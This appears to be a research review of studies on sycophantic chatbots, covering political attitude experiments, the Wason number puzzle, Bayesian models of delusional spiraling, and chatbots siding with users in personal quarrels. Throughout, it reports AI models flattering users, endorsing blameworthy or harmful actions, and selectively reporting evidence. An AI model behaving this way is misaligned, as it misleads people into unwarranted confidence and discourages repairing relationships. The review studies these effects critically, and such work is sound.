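If the same process works with machines, a chatbot that says "you're right" and adds nothing should still harden a user's opinion.

### Three experiments on agreeable chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, covering four political topics and four AI models. They released the paper as a preprint in September 2025. It had not yet been peer reviewed as of January 2026, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

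The first experiment had 1,083 American participants, split into four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate and affirm the participant's perspective in one group, and to question the participant's beliefs and encourage openness to other views in another. In the third, the model had no special instructions. The control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were about it.

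Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

If both extremity figures compare with the control group, the two chatbots' users ended up about 5 points apart, and agreement accounts for just over half of that gap.

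These shifts are small compared with the average of 9.4 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. But many of those participants initially disagreed with the chatbot, and most Americans have probably heard the main arguments about gun control many times.

Brauer and colleagues' work reveals a weakness in the control group. People who chatted about pets never had to put their views on gun control into words, and doing so might have caused some of the hardening among people whose chatbot agreed with them. But people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot also had to state their views, and they became less extreme, so stating an opinion can't have been the main influence on them.

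In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5, using the same four kinds of conversation. Across the three experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots made them less so.

Agreeing chatbots also made participants more likely to rate themselves better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Facts about gun control or immigration are no evidence that someone is unusually empathetic, so flattery or approval seems a more likely cause of this effect than argument.

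Tianqi Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that a chatbot opposing people's views shifted their opinions more than one reinforcing them, although people trusted the opposing one less. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot then expressed more agreement with their partner in an online discussion, so agreeing with people doesn't necessarily make them more argumentative with the next person.

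### Facts and validation

The agreeing chatbot had both validated the user and given him facts that supported his side. The third experiment separated the two. It had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the agreeing chatbots backed up their agreement with facts, and others only validated the user. The researchers divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way.

People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one when the chatbots gave facts. Iyer reports no such difference when they gave none. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

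This conflicts with what Baron and colleagues' studies would predict, since ratings in those studies became more extreme after agreement and less extreme after contradiction, apparently without any need for arguments. When the chatbots gave no facts, whether they agreed made no detectable difference to how extreme people's views were. People may not regard a chatbot's bare opinion on immigration as evidence, as they might a dentist's opinion of a chair that the dentist has watched hundreds of patients sit in. Political views are also older and firmer than a first impression of a stranger or a chair, so a few words of approval may affect them less.

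The evidence that facts and validation have different effects is weaker than it sounds. A significant difference in one comparison and none in the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ. If the control group and the four chatbot groups were equal in size, each had only about 240 people. The comparison between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots also combines the hardening effect of one with the softening effect of the other, so it can't show by itself how much supportive facts hardened people's views.

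The conclusion is more credible, however, because facts and evidence also persuaded people most in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It would be surprising if facts could change people's positions but not make their existing positions more extreme. Batista and Griffiths also predict, from a Bayesian argument, that people grow more confident when they mistake selected evidence for a fair sample.

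Participants seem to have made that mistake. They viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. The people in Lee and Lee's experiment who saw through their "yes-men" could compare them with a dissenting chatbot, but a user with only one agreeing chatbot has no such comparison to show him what it left out.

Validation may make the omission harder to notice. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review that Rathje co-wrote, summarises the third experiment as showing that validation mainly increased enjoyment and positive perceptions of the chatbot. If so, a warm tone would do little to change a person's opinion directly, but it could keep them reading the facts that change it.

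Of the 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly gave in to a user's factual or logical error. Only 16 dealt with subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as selecting evidence or leaving out alternatives. A developer could train a model to stop saying "great point" and still leave most of the effect on political attitudes in place.

### Chatbots without special instructions

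In these experiments, researchers instructed the agreeing chatbots to agree, but most people use chatbots without special instructions. Rathje and colleagues expected GPT-4o without them to make attitudes more extreme as well. According to Iyer, it did not do so significantly. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise read the paper as finding "no effect of standard models" on any of the four issues.

This result is easy to miss because the paper's abstract omits it, and Hedrih's article describes the group that talked to an unmodified chatbot without reporting how that group's attitudes changed, if at all. The harm that press accounts stress comes from chatbots that researchers had told to validate people. The experiments give no good evidence that an ordinary chatbot hardens political attitudes.

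They don't prove that it has no effect, either. The third experiment had no unmodified chatbot, and Claude and Gemini took part only with instructions, so the finding covers only GPT-4o and GPT-5. If the groups in the first experiment were equal in size, each had about 270 people, which might be too few to detect an effect much smaller than 2.68 points.

Iyer infers that the unmodified GPT-4o didn't behave like a sycophantic chatbot, but it might have sided with people while also mentioning facts that didn't suit them. A measure of extremity can't distinguish between these possibilities, and a model's behaviour may depend on the topic. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on a test of personal advice and interpersonal conflicts, despite OpenAI's changes to reduce sycophancy.

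Some observers expect ordinary chatbots to have the opposite effect. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AIs tend to steer users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If that is true of political conversations, a chatbot with an agreeable tone could still move people with extreme views towards the middle.

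### A chatbot from one's own party

Rathje's chatbots took the user's side without claiming to belong to the user's political group. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot a party affiliation as well as an opinion. This might make persuasion through social comparison possible after all, since a user could see the chatbot as representing people like himself.

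In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position on it. GPT-4.1 summarised each description, and participants could correct the summary. They then rated how much they agreed with the summary and how much they thought each party would. Next they had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as representing their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed US tariff policy might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed it.

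People usually expect their own party to agree with them and the other party to disagree. Kim and colleagues predicted that chatbots breaking this pattern would reduce polarisation the most. Their main measure was affective polarisation, or how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On scales from 0 to 100, the gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

The other-party chatbot that agreed with participants had the largest effect. It left the gap between their warmth towards their own party and the other party 5.29 points smaller than the own-party chatbot that agreed did, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. The own-party chatbot that disagreed left the gap 3.12 points smaller, mainly because participants felt less warm towards their own party. These two chatbots also made the parties' positions on the issue seem closer together,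 by 9.64 and 4.62 points respectively.

Among Republicans, only agreement from a chatbot of the other party had a significant effect, whereas among Democrats, disagreement from a chatbot of their own party did too. Disagreement from a chatbot of the other party also seemed to reduce the gap, by 3.02 points, but this result disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

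None of the chatbots detectably changed how extreme people's own opinions were, relative to the own-party chatbot that agreed. Kim and colleagues measured this as

A = s × (rating after − rating before),

where s is 1 for people who started above the midpoint of 50 and −1 for those who started below it. A positive A means that someone moved further in his original direction. This measure handles people who change sides better than one that compares distances from the midpoint. Someone who drops from 70 to 20 scores −50, whereas the distance measure would count him as 10 points more extreme.

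But the ratings left little room for hardening. Participants rated a summary of their own position, which they had just checked, so most presumably agreed with it strongly from the start. A person who begins at 95 can't rise more than 5 points, however much their confidence grows.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the main questions again. The differences in affective polarisation had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them saw their party as 3.89 points further from their own position.

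Kim and colleagues warn that AI systems that seek to align with partisans could amplify their biases, but their experiment doesn't test this. Every comparison used the own-party chatbot that agreed with the user as the baseline, and every participant had a political conversation. The differences between the groups would look the same whether that chatbot increased people's hostility towards the other party or left it unchanged.

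The experiment does show that the effects of the same support can depend on who appears to give it. Both agreeing chatbots took the participant's side, but people learned more about the parties from the other party's chatbot, which they had expected to disagree. They expected agreement from their own party's chatbot and found it the most satisfying. If social comparison had been at work, their own party's chatbot should also have made their opinions more extreme than the other party's did, but Kim and colleagues found no sign of that.

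## A number puzzle: confidence that rises without accuracy

Political opinions rarely have a right answer, so the experiments on them could show that people became more certain, but not whether they had good reason to be. Testing the fifth prediction, that agreement raises confidence but not accuracy, requires questions with checkable answers. Psychologists who study human advice have used questions about sports results, calories and dots.

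### Confidence without better answers

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, had people discuss a decision with others and then make it alone. When people predicted sports results, discussion made them more confident but no more accurate, and no better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones. In dilemmas about risk, people often kept to their choice even when everyone they spoke to disagreed with it.

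Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people don't mainly use discussion to gather information. Explaining a choice forces people to build a case for it, which makes the choice look better. In their third study, people became more confident after building a case alone. A user who types out why he should lend his brother money may therefore feel surer before the chatbot replies.

An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, fits this explanation. It asked 200 Americans to discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one had mild instructions to agree, one had strong instructions to agree, and one was told to put accuracy first. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ significantly between versions.

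The versions differed more in how often confidence fell. It fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, 3.6 per cent with the unmodified one and 9.7 per cent with the strongly agreeable one, so drops didn't become steadily rarer as the chatbot became more agreeable. The overall evidence for a difference was borderline.

AI advice can also improve accuracy, which the later experiment on thirty decisions tests directly. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after AI advice written in various rhetorical styles. Most styles made their judgements more accurate, but every style raised their confidence, so feeling surer was a poor guide to whether the advice had helped.

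### Advisers who agree

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) studied what happens when advisers agree because someone chose them for their similar opinions. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. The three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100 on half the trials, and from those closest to the participant's own estimate on the other half.

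A heading on the screen told participants whether the estimates they saw had been chosen at random or for closeness to their own. According to extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, their confidence rose only when the estimates had been chosen for closeness. They bet on their own accuracy in 58 per cent of those trials and 42 per cent of the others. Yet Yaniv and colleagues reported in a 2008 conference abstract that participants' revised estimates were more accurate after they saw the random ones.

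In a pool of 100 estimates, almost any reasonable guess has a few close neighbours, so finding them provides almost no information about the yogurt. People gained confidence from them anyway, which suggests that a chatbot's agreement might still reassure users when a label warns them that it tends to agree.

People also use agreement to decide whom to trust. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had participants judge which of two boxes contained more dots, hear a virtual adviser's opinion, and then answer again. Participants' first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time. In the second of three experiments, 46 people had four advisers. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. Within each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 60 per cent.

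Half the participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Those without this feedback rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved their answers. Even participants with feedback gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed more often.

This habit is sensible when the adviser forms his opinion independently. If a participant is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, they agree on a two-choice question with probability

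ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A participant who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an independent adviser on 62 per cent of trials if the adviser is 80 per cent accurate, and on 54 per cent if the adviser is 60 per cent accurate. Agreement is therefore a rough sign of an independent adviser's accuracy. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, which used independent advisers, people without feedback learned something about which advisers were more accurate.

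A chatbot that has just read the user's opinion isn't independent in this sense. Users often get no feedback either. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to confront his landlord will never find out what would have happened if he had kept quiet.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence that a person is right only as far as the adviser agrees more often when he is right than when he is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

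odds after = odds before × P(agrees | right) / P(agrees | wrong).

Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of something, so the odds that he is right are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. He asks a discerning adviser, who agrees with him 80 per cent of the time when he is right and 30 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If the adviser agrees, the odds become 1.5 × 0.80/0.30 = 4, and the user should now be 80 per cent sure.

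A sycophant agrees 95 per cent of the time when the user is right and 90 per cent when he is wrong. Its agreement raises the odds that he is right only from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95/0.90 = 1.58, so he should be 61 per cent sure. If he mistakes the sycophant for a discerning adviser, he will be 80 per cent sure instead. His answer is no worse than before, but he is 19 percentage points more confident than he should be.

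Imagine 100 such users, 60 of them right. The discerning adviser approves of 48 who are right and 12 who are wrong, so a fifth of those it approves of are wrong. The sycophant approves of 57 who are right and 36 who are wrong. It gives all 93 the same encouragement, though more than a third of them are wrong.

The error grows with repetition. A user who takes three approving replies for independent opinions from a discerning adviser will raise his confidence from 60 per cent to 97 per cent. Three independent approvals from the sycophant would justify only 64 per cent, and replies from one chatbot overlap so much that they justify less. The sycophant's rare objections are stronger evidence than its approvals. It disagrees 5 per cent of the time when the user is right and 10 per cent when he is wrong, so an objection halves the odds that he is right and should lower his confidence from 60 per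 cent to 43 per cent.

Pescetelli and Yeung's four advisers show that how often an adviser agrees can differ greatly from how strongly that agreement suggests the participant is right. The table gives, as percentages, the advisers' intended agreement rates and the chance that a participant who was initially 70 per cent likely to be right is right, given that the adviser agreed.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Chance of being right after agreement |
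|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 93 | 50 | 81 |
| Accurate, agrees less often | 79 | 17 | 92 |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 79 | 83 | 69 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less often | 64 | 50 | 75 |

Agreement from the inaccurate adviser who agreed often was very slight evidence that the participant was wrong, since it was more common when the participant was wrong. Agreement from the accurate adviser who agreed less often was the strongest evidence that the participant was right. Participants who got no feedback had no way to know this.

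An ordinary chatbot is probably between the discerning adviser and the sycophant. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, a user repeatedly pushed GPT-5.4-mini towards an incorrect answer. Without special instructions, the model finished with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time, so it was wrong in about 40 per cent of cases. When strongly instructed to agree, it was wrong in 91 per cent. On factual questions, the sycophant in the example is therefore more like a chatbot told to agree than one given no special instructions.

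### Guessing a rule from three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested whether a chatbot's choice of examples can raise confidence without improving accuracy. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically propose 8-10-12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was just "increasing numbers", so such tests could never expose the mistake.

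In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. The 557 participants began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The chatbot then gave them another triple, and they answered again. There were three rounds, so participants saw only two new triples.

The experiment compared five chatbots. The table shows how each one chose its examples and how many people ended with the right rule.

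| Chatbot | Choice of examples | Found the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even-number triples from a fixed list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5 |
| Disconfirming | Triples that broke the person's rule but fitted the true one | 14.1 |
| Agreeable | No instructions about examples, but told to make people feel intelligent and correct | 11.8 |
| Confirming | Triples that fitted both the person's rule and the true one | 8.4 |
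| Default | No instructions beyond running the task | 5.9 |

Confidence moved in almost the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random examples. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot, but were much less confident by the end.

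### The sampling argument

The experiment is based on the sampling argument mentioned earlier, in which a perfectly rational user mistakes selected examples for a fair sample. The full argument has five steps.

1. After the first example, d₀, the user gives each possible rule h a probability, p(h | d₀). He states one rule, h\*, choosing likelier rules more often.

2. A fair adviser ignores h\* and picks the next example, d₁, from everything the true rule allows. The user multiplies his belief in each rule by how well it predicted the example: p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). As examples accumulate, the rule that best predicts them wins. If the true rule is among those he is considering, he will find it.

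3. A sycophantic adviser picks d₁ from the examples that h\* would produce. The user doesn't know this and revises his beliefs exactly as before.

4. Across many such users, the average belief in each rule stays where it was: E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀). The users state rules in proportion to their beliefs, and the adviser takes its examples from those rules, so the users as a group see just the examples they already expected. They learn nothing.

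5. A single user who keeps stating the same rule sees one example after another that fits it, and he grows more and more certain.

A calculation shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose the triples use only even numbers from 2 to 20. If the rule is "even numbers going up by two", there are 8 possible triples. If the rule is "any even numbers", in any order and with repeats allowed, there are 1,000. A triple such as 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one, so a user who thinks it was picked at random should multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 125. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had just said "going up by two", it would have made the same choice under either rule, and the odds shouldn't change. A random triple such as 14-2-8 would have ruled out his guess.

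### Weaknesses in the experiment

The most striking result is the large difference between random examples and the default chatbot, but it wasn't among the hypotheses that Batista and Griffiths registered in advance. Also, 16.1 per cent of people given random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those given confirming ones. If confused people were more likely to leave, the random group looks more successful than it was. But even if the same 16.1 per cent left before stating a final rule and none of them would have found it, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 per cent, four times the default chatbot's.

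The comparison closest to the theory gave a weaker result. People with confirming examples found the rule less often than people with disconfirming ones (8.4 versus 14.1 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.143). A disconfirming example may not have helped much because it removed only one wrong guess. Someone who abandons "going up by two" after seeing 2-8-14 can move to "going up by equal steps" or "increasing even numbers", which are also wrong.

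The default chatbot also did not make people much more confident. It raised their confidence by 5.4 points. The gap in confidence between them and the people who saw random examples was 62 points, but about nine tenths of that came from a fall in the random-example group. Heath and Gonzalez's third study suggests that stating the same rule three times might produce a small rise by itself. Including a group that reconsidered 2-4-6 without new examples would have tested this.

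It is also doubtful whether the default chatbot was being agreeable. Batista and Griffiths found its discovery rate statistically equivalent to the confirming chatbot's, but their test counted rates as equivalent even if they differed by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either rate. Users of the chatbot told to flatter people found the rule twice as often as users of the default one, although chance could explain the difference. If agreeableness were the problem, the flattering chatbot should have done the most damage.

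The default chatbot may just have been bad at choosing examples. A model asked to run a number puzzle might continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 because those are the obvious next numbers. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model might treat a stated guess as something to verify, favour examples that continue the pattern coherently, or agree because its training rewarded agreement. Only the last is sycophancy in the usual sense, though all of them could leave a user overconfident.

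The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the whole study, and the puzzle didn't matter to them. Participants also couldn't propose their own triples, whereas Wason's participants could. Someone using a real chatbot can easily avoid gaining confidence without accuracy by asking for the best counterexample to his theory, if he thinks to ask.

### An ideal reasoner in a long conversation

Two new examples are too few to show what happens over a long conversation. Journalists have described people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after weeks of talking to a chatbot. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model to test whether agreement alone could produce such a spiral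 in someone who reasons perfectly.

The model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. The user starts out considering yes and no equally likely. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, choosing yes or no in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each points to the true answer with a probability of 3/5 and to the false one with a probability of 2/5.
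3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 1.5, so she reaches 99 per cent once she has heard 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

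The rate of spirals rose with π, was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1, and reached 50 per cent when every reply was sycophantic. The chatbot in the model supports whichever opinion the user voices, which makes her more likely to voice it again, but it isn't designed to promote any particular opinion. Half the simulated users therefore became sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because the evidence didn't depend on what the user had said.

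Banning false statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still choose which of its two pieces to report. The chance that at least one of them supports the false answer is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false answer only 40 per cent of the time. So once a user leans the wrong way, a selective chatbot will support her more often than not, and she will move further toward the false answer.

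### When the user suspects the chatbot

Chandra and colleagues then considered a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates π along with the answer to her question. If the chatbot agrees with everything, she soon notices, stops trusting it and stays near 50:50. The risk is greater when the chatbot is sycophantic only some of the time, because she still has reason to listen. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became rarer from 0.6 upwards.

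A suspicious user did slightly worse with a chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy. With the truthful chatbot, the rate was significantly above the baseline whenever π was 0.2 or more.

These increases were small. The trade publication PPC Land points out that the charts for suspicious users only go up to 1.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for unsuspecting ones. The increases had to be small, because anyone who starts at 50:50 and correctly understands how a source might choose its replies will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood at most once in 99 times, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. Spirals are common only among users who reason perfectly from a false belief about the chatbot, the same mistake that misleads Batista and Griffiths'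 user. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

Real people might do worse than the suspicious user in the model. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on anyway, and the people in Yaniv and colleagues' experiment gained confidence from estimates they knew had been chosen to match their own. But real people can also learn from friends, newspapers and doctors, while the simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot.

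Some accounts overstate the result. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls it a formal mathematical proof and describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed". The result comes from a simulation whose parameters Chandra and colleagues chose for plausibility, and in most of the conditions they tested, most users never spiralled. They report that a stricter threshold or a user who starts closer to the truth lowers the rate of spiralling but does not change the pattern.

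Records of real conversations offer some support for a feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages, and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. We would expect this if the chatbots' agreement strengthened users' beliefs, but the better fit doesn't prove that it did. Because every user in the sample had already shown delusional thinking, the logs also can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

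## Personal quarrels: an AI's approval against other people's disapproval

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel has often just heard from another person that he was wrong. If the chatbot takes his side, it may help him resist that criticism even if he owes an apology, as a partner helped Asch's students resist the majority.

The work on social sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, is the closest test of the ally prediction. They measured how often chatbots side with people whom a human crowd has blamed, and then how that support affects people's view of a dispute.

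### How often chatbots take the writer's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

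Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, but this figure is a gap in percentage points. Among replies that took a clear stand on the advice requests, people endorsed the writer's action 39 per cent of the time and the models averaged about 87 per cent, more than twice as often. These rates exclude most replies, from people and models alike, because they took no clear stand. When the researchers counted every reply, two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed the writer less often than people did.

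The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of the forum posts. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. A human reader replied that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions on which they took a clear stand.

The 51 per cent is hard to interpret by itself because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and tossing a coin would have given almost the same result. A better test is to describe one quarrel from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026) did this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, with 1,000 disputes and four newer models. In one pair of accounts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother describes the same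 evening. Tossing a coin would clear both parties a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both 43 per cent of the time in the consumer chat app, and 82 per cent through the programming interface that most researchers use. That model was an exception. The chat apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces, so published tests may understate how much approval ordinary users get.

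Strangers on a forum may also be a harsh standard. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, assistants and neutral outsiders. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral. They leave open whether a writer's friends would have answered more like the chatbots.

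### Eight rounds about a real quarrel

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed in advance, on 2,405 Americans in total. Two used vignettes, or short written scenarios. Participants imagined being the writer in one of four forum disputes where the crowd had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one, the writer announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the writer did, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

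In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure in their preprint.

1. Participants read about ambiguous situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Only those who had experienced something "very similar" could continue.
2. They briefly described what had happened and gave their side of the story.
3. They had eight rounds of conversation with a version of GPT-4o. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and could suggest an apology or other action only if the user asked about it.
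4. Participants answered the same questions as in the vignette experiments, and then learned that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance.

The Decoder describes two sample chats about an uninvited sibling. The approving chatbot praised the user's efforts to communicate, while the disapproving one called the exclusion unjustified and urged the user to consider the sibling's perspective.

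The table gives the difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Vignettes, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
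| Live chats about real conflicts | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real. Judging by the percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues report, people who received approval rated themselves at about 5.3 in the first vignette experiment and 5.2 in the live chats. People who received disapproval averaged about 3.3 and 4.2. The experiments therefore differed mostly in how people responded to disapproval. People probably find it easier to accept blame on behalf of a stranger in a story than for something they have done themselves.

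Being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology is due, and it is unclear how many of the live-chat participants were in the wrong. Nobody had judged their real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately chosen situations in which either side might have a case.

The approving chatbot had been instructed to approve. The political experiments also used instructed chatbots, and unmodified ones had no detectable effect on attitudes. Instructions may matter less in personal quarrels, because when ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continued the same conversations, they endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

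### A friendly tone and a human label

In the first vignette experiment, half the replies were plain and half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong". The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval. For how right people felt, the 95 per cent interval for that change runs from −0.51 to 0.38, which is small compared with the two-point effect of approval.

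In the second vignette experiment, everyone read plain replies written by an AI, but half the participants believed that another person had written them. Who they believed had written the replies made no significant difference to either judgement, and approval had a similar effect in both groups. However, Cheng and colleagues don't show that the two effects were equal. The margin of error for the effect of approval implies a margin of about half a point for the difference between the two effects, so believing the replies came from an AI could have weakened or strengthened the effect by nearly a third without the experiment detecting it.

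People rated replies they thought a human had written 0.64 points higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. The largest gap was in moral trust, at 1.09 points. Even so, they seem to have accepted the AI's verdict about as readily as a human's.

This result fits poorly with theories in which influence depends on human presence. If approval worked by making people feel accepted by another person, the human label should have increased its effect. According to *More Isn't Always Better*, research on robots suggests that more human-like machines exert more normative pressure, but a friendly tone made no detectable difference here. The simplest explanation is that people took the reply as information about who was right. Consistent with this, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

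But the supposed human was an unseen stranger who had written one paragraph. No one was watching or waiting for an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the pressure of an audience. The result also fits Nass and Moon's view that people apply social rules to computers, which would make a machine's approval social too.

Many users may not notice that the chatbot has taken their side. Stanford News (2026) reports that the models rarely told users directly that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. When participants in the experiments wrote down their impressions, 7 per cent of those with an approving AI mentioned that it was objective or unbiased, compared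 with 8 per cent of those with a disapproving one.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning might help if users mistake approval for a neutral verdict. The study used the same eight-round procedure with 2,610 people and a chatbot that always approved. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust and perceived objectivity, but had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew.

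The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, but their results support this less clearly than the title suggests. The second banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had also set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and the interval for the second measure extends to a drop of 0.19, so a small protective effect is still possible.

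### Approval or criticism

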